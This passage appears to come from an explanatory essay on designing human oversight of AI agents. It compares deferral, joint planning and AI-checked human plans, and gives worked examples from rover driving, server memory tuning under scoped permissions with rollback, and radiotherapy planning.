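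| Deferral | Cases the AI system finds uncertain | Little time | Ambiguous or unusual cases | Confident mistakes |
| Joint planning | Choices as the plan develops | Many expert hours, less independence | Missing facts and preferences | Assumptions the planners share |
| People plan, AI checks | Alerts about their own plan | Planning time, but cheap checks | Slips and omissions | Facts missing from the record |

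These arrangements work best together. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 59% of the answers about giving agents more autonomy included a request for work that people could limit, observe or reverse. One developer wanted to "decide exactly what the agent can access, modify, delete, or deploy" without supervising every action. An approved plan with enforced permissions comes close to providing that control.

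For a rover drive, the signal delay rules out supervising the drive live or approving each movement. A mistake could end the mission, so the plan needs expert sign-off. The rover planners could first use ground-level images to mark places to avoid, then let the AI system draw a route around them. Someone who did not mark the hazards would then review and sign the route. If part of the ground is hard to judge, the team can approve a short drive and look at new images before going on. Having the AI system defer to experts when it is unsure would add little protection, because it may be confident about sand it can't recognise.

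Suppose an AI system adjusts a web service's memory limit 30 times a week, and an engineer can undo each change in a minute. If a review costs $15, a bad change costs $50, and the reviewer catches 63% of faults, reviewing every change saves money only when nearly half of them are faulty. It is better for an engineer to sign off once on a general procedure that sets the highest and lowest permitted limits. The agent gets an account that can change only this setting, and it tries each change on one server first. Software reverses the change if errors increase, and an engineer inspects three changes a week. A change that deletes data or alters permissions falls outside the procedure and needs its own sign-off.

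A mistake in a radiotherapy plan can cause severe and permanent harm, and the patient may not notice it until much later, so checking only a sample of plans is not enough. The software drafts the plan, and a separate program recalculates the dose. A physicist then compares the plan with the oncologist's original prescription, and the oncologist approves the contours and the final version. Approving each beam separately would not help, because every beam could be correct for the wrong target. During treatment, the therapists watch the patient and can stop the machine if the patient moves. The clinic can also examine a sample of completed treatments for recurring faults.
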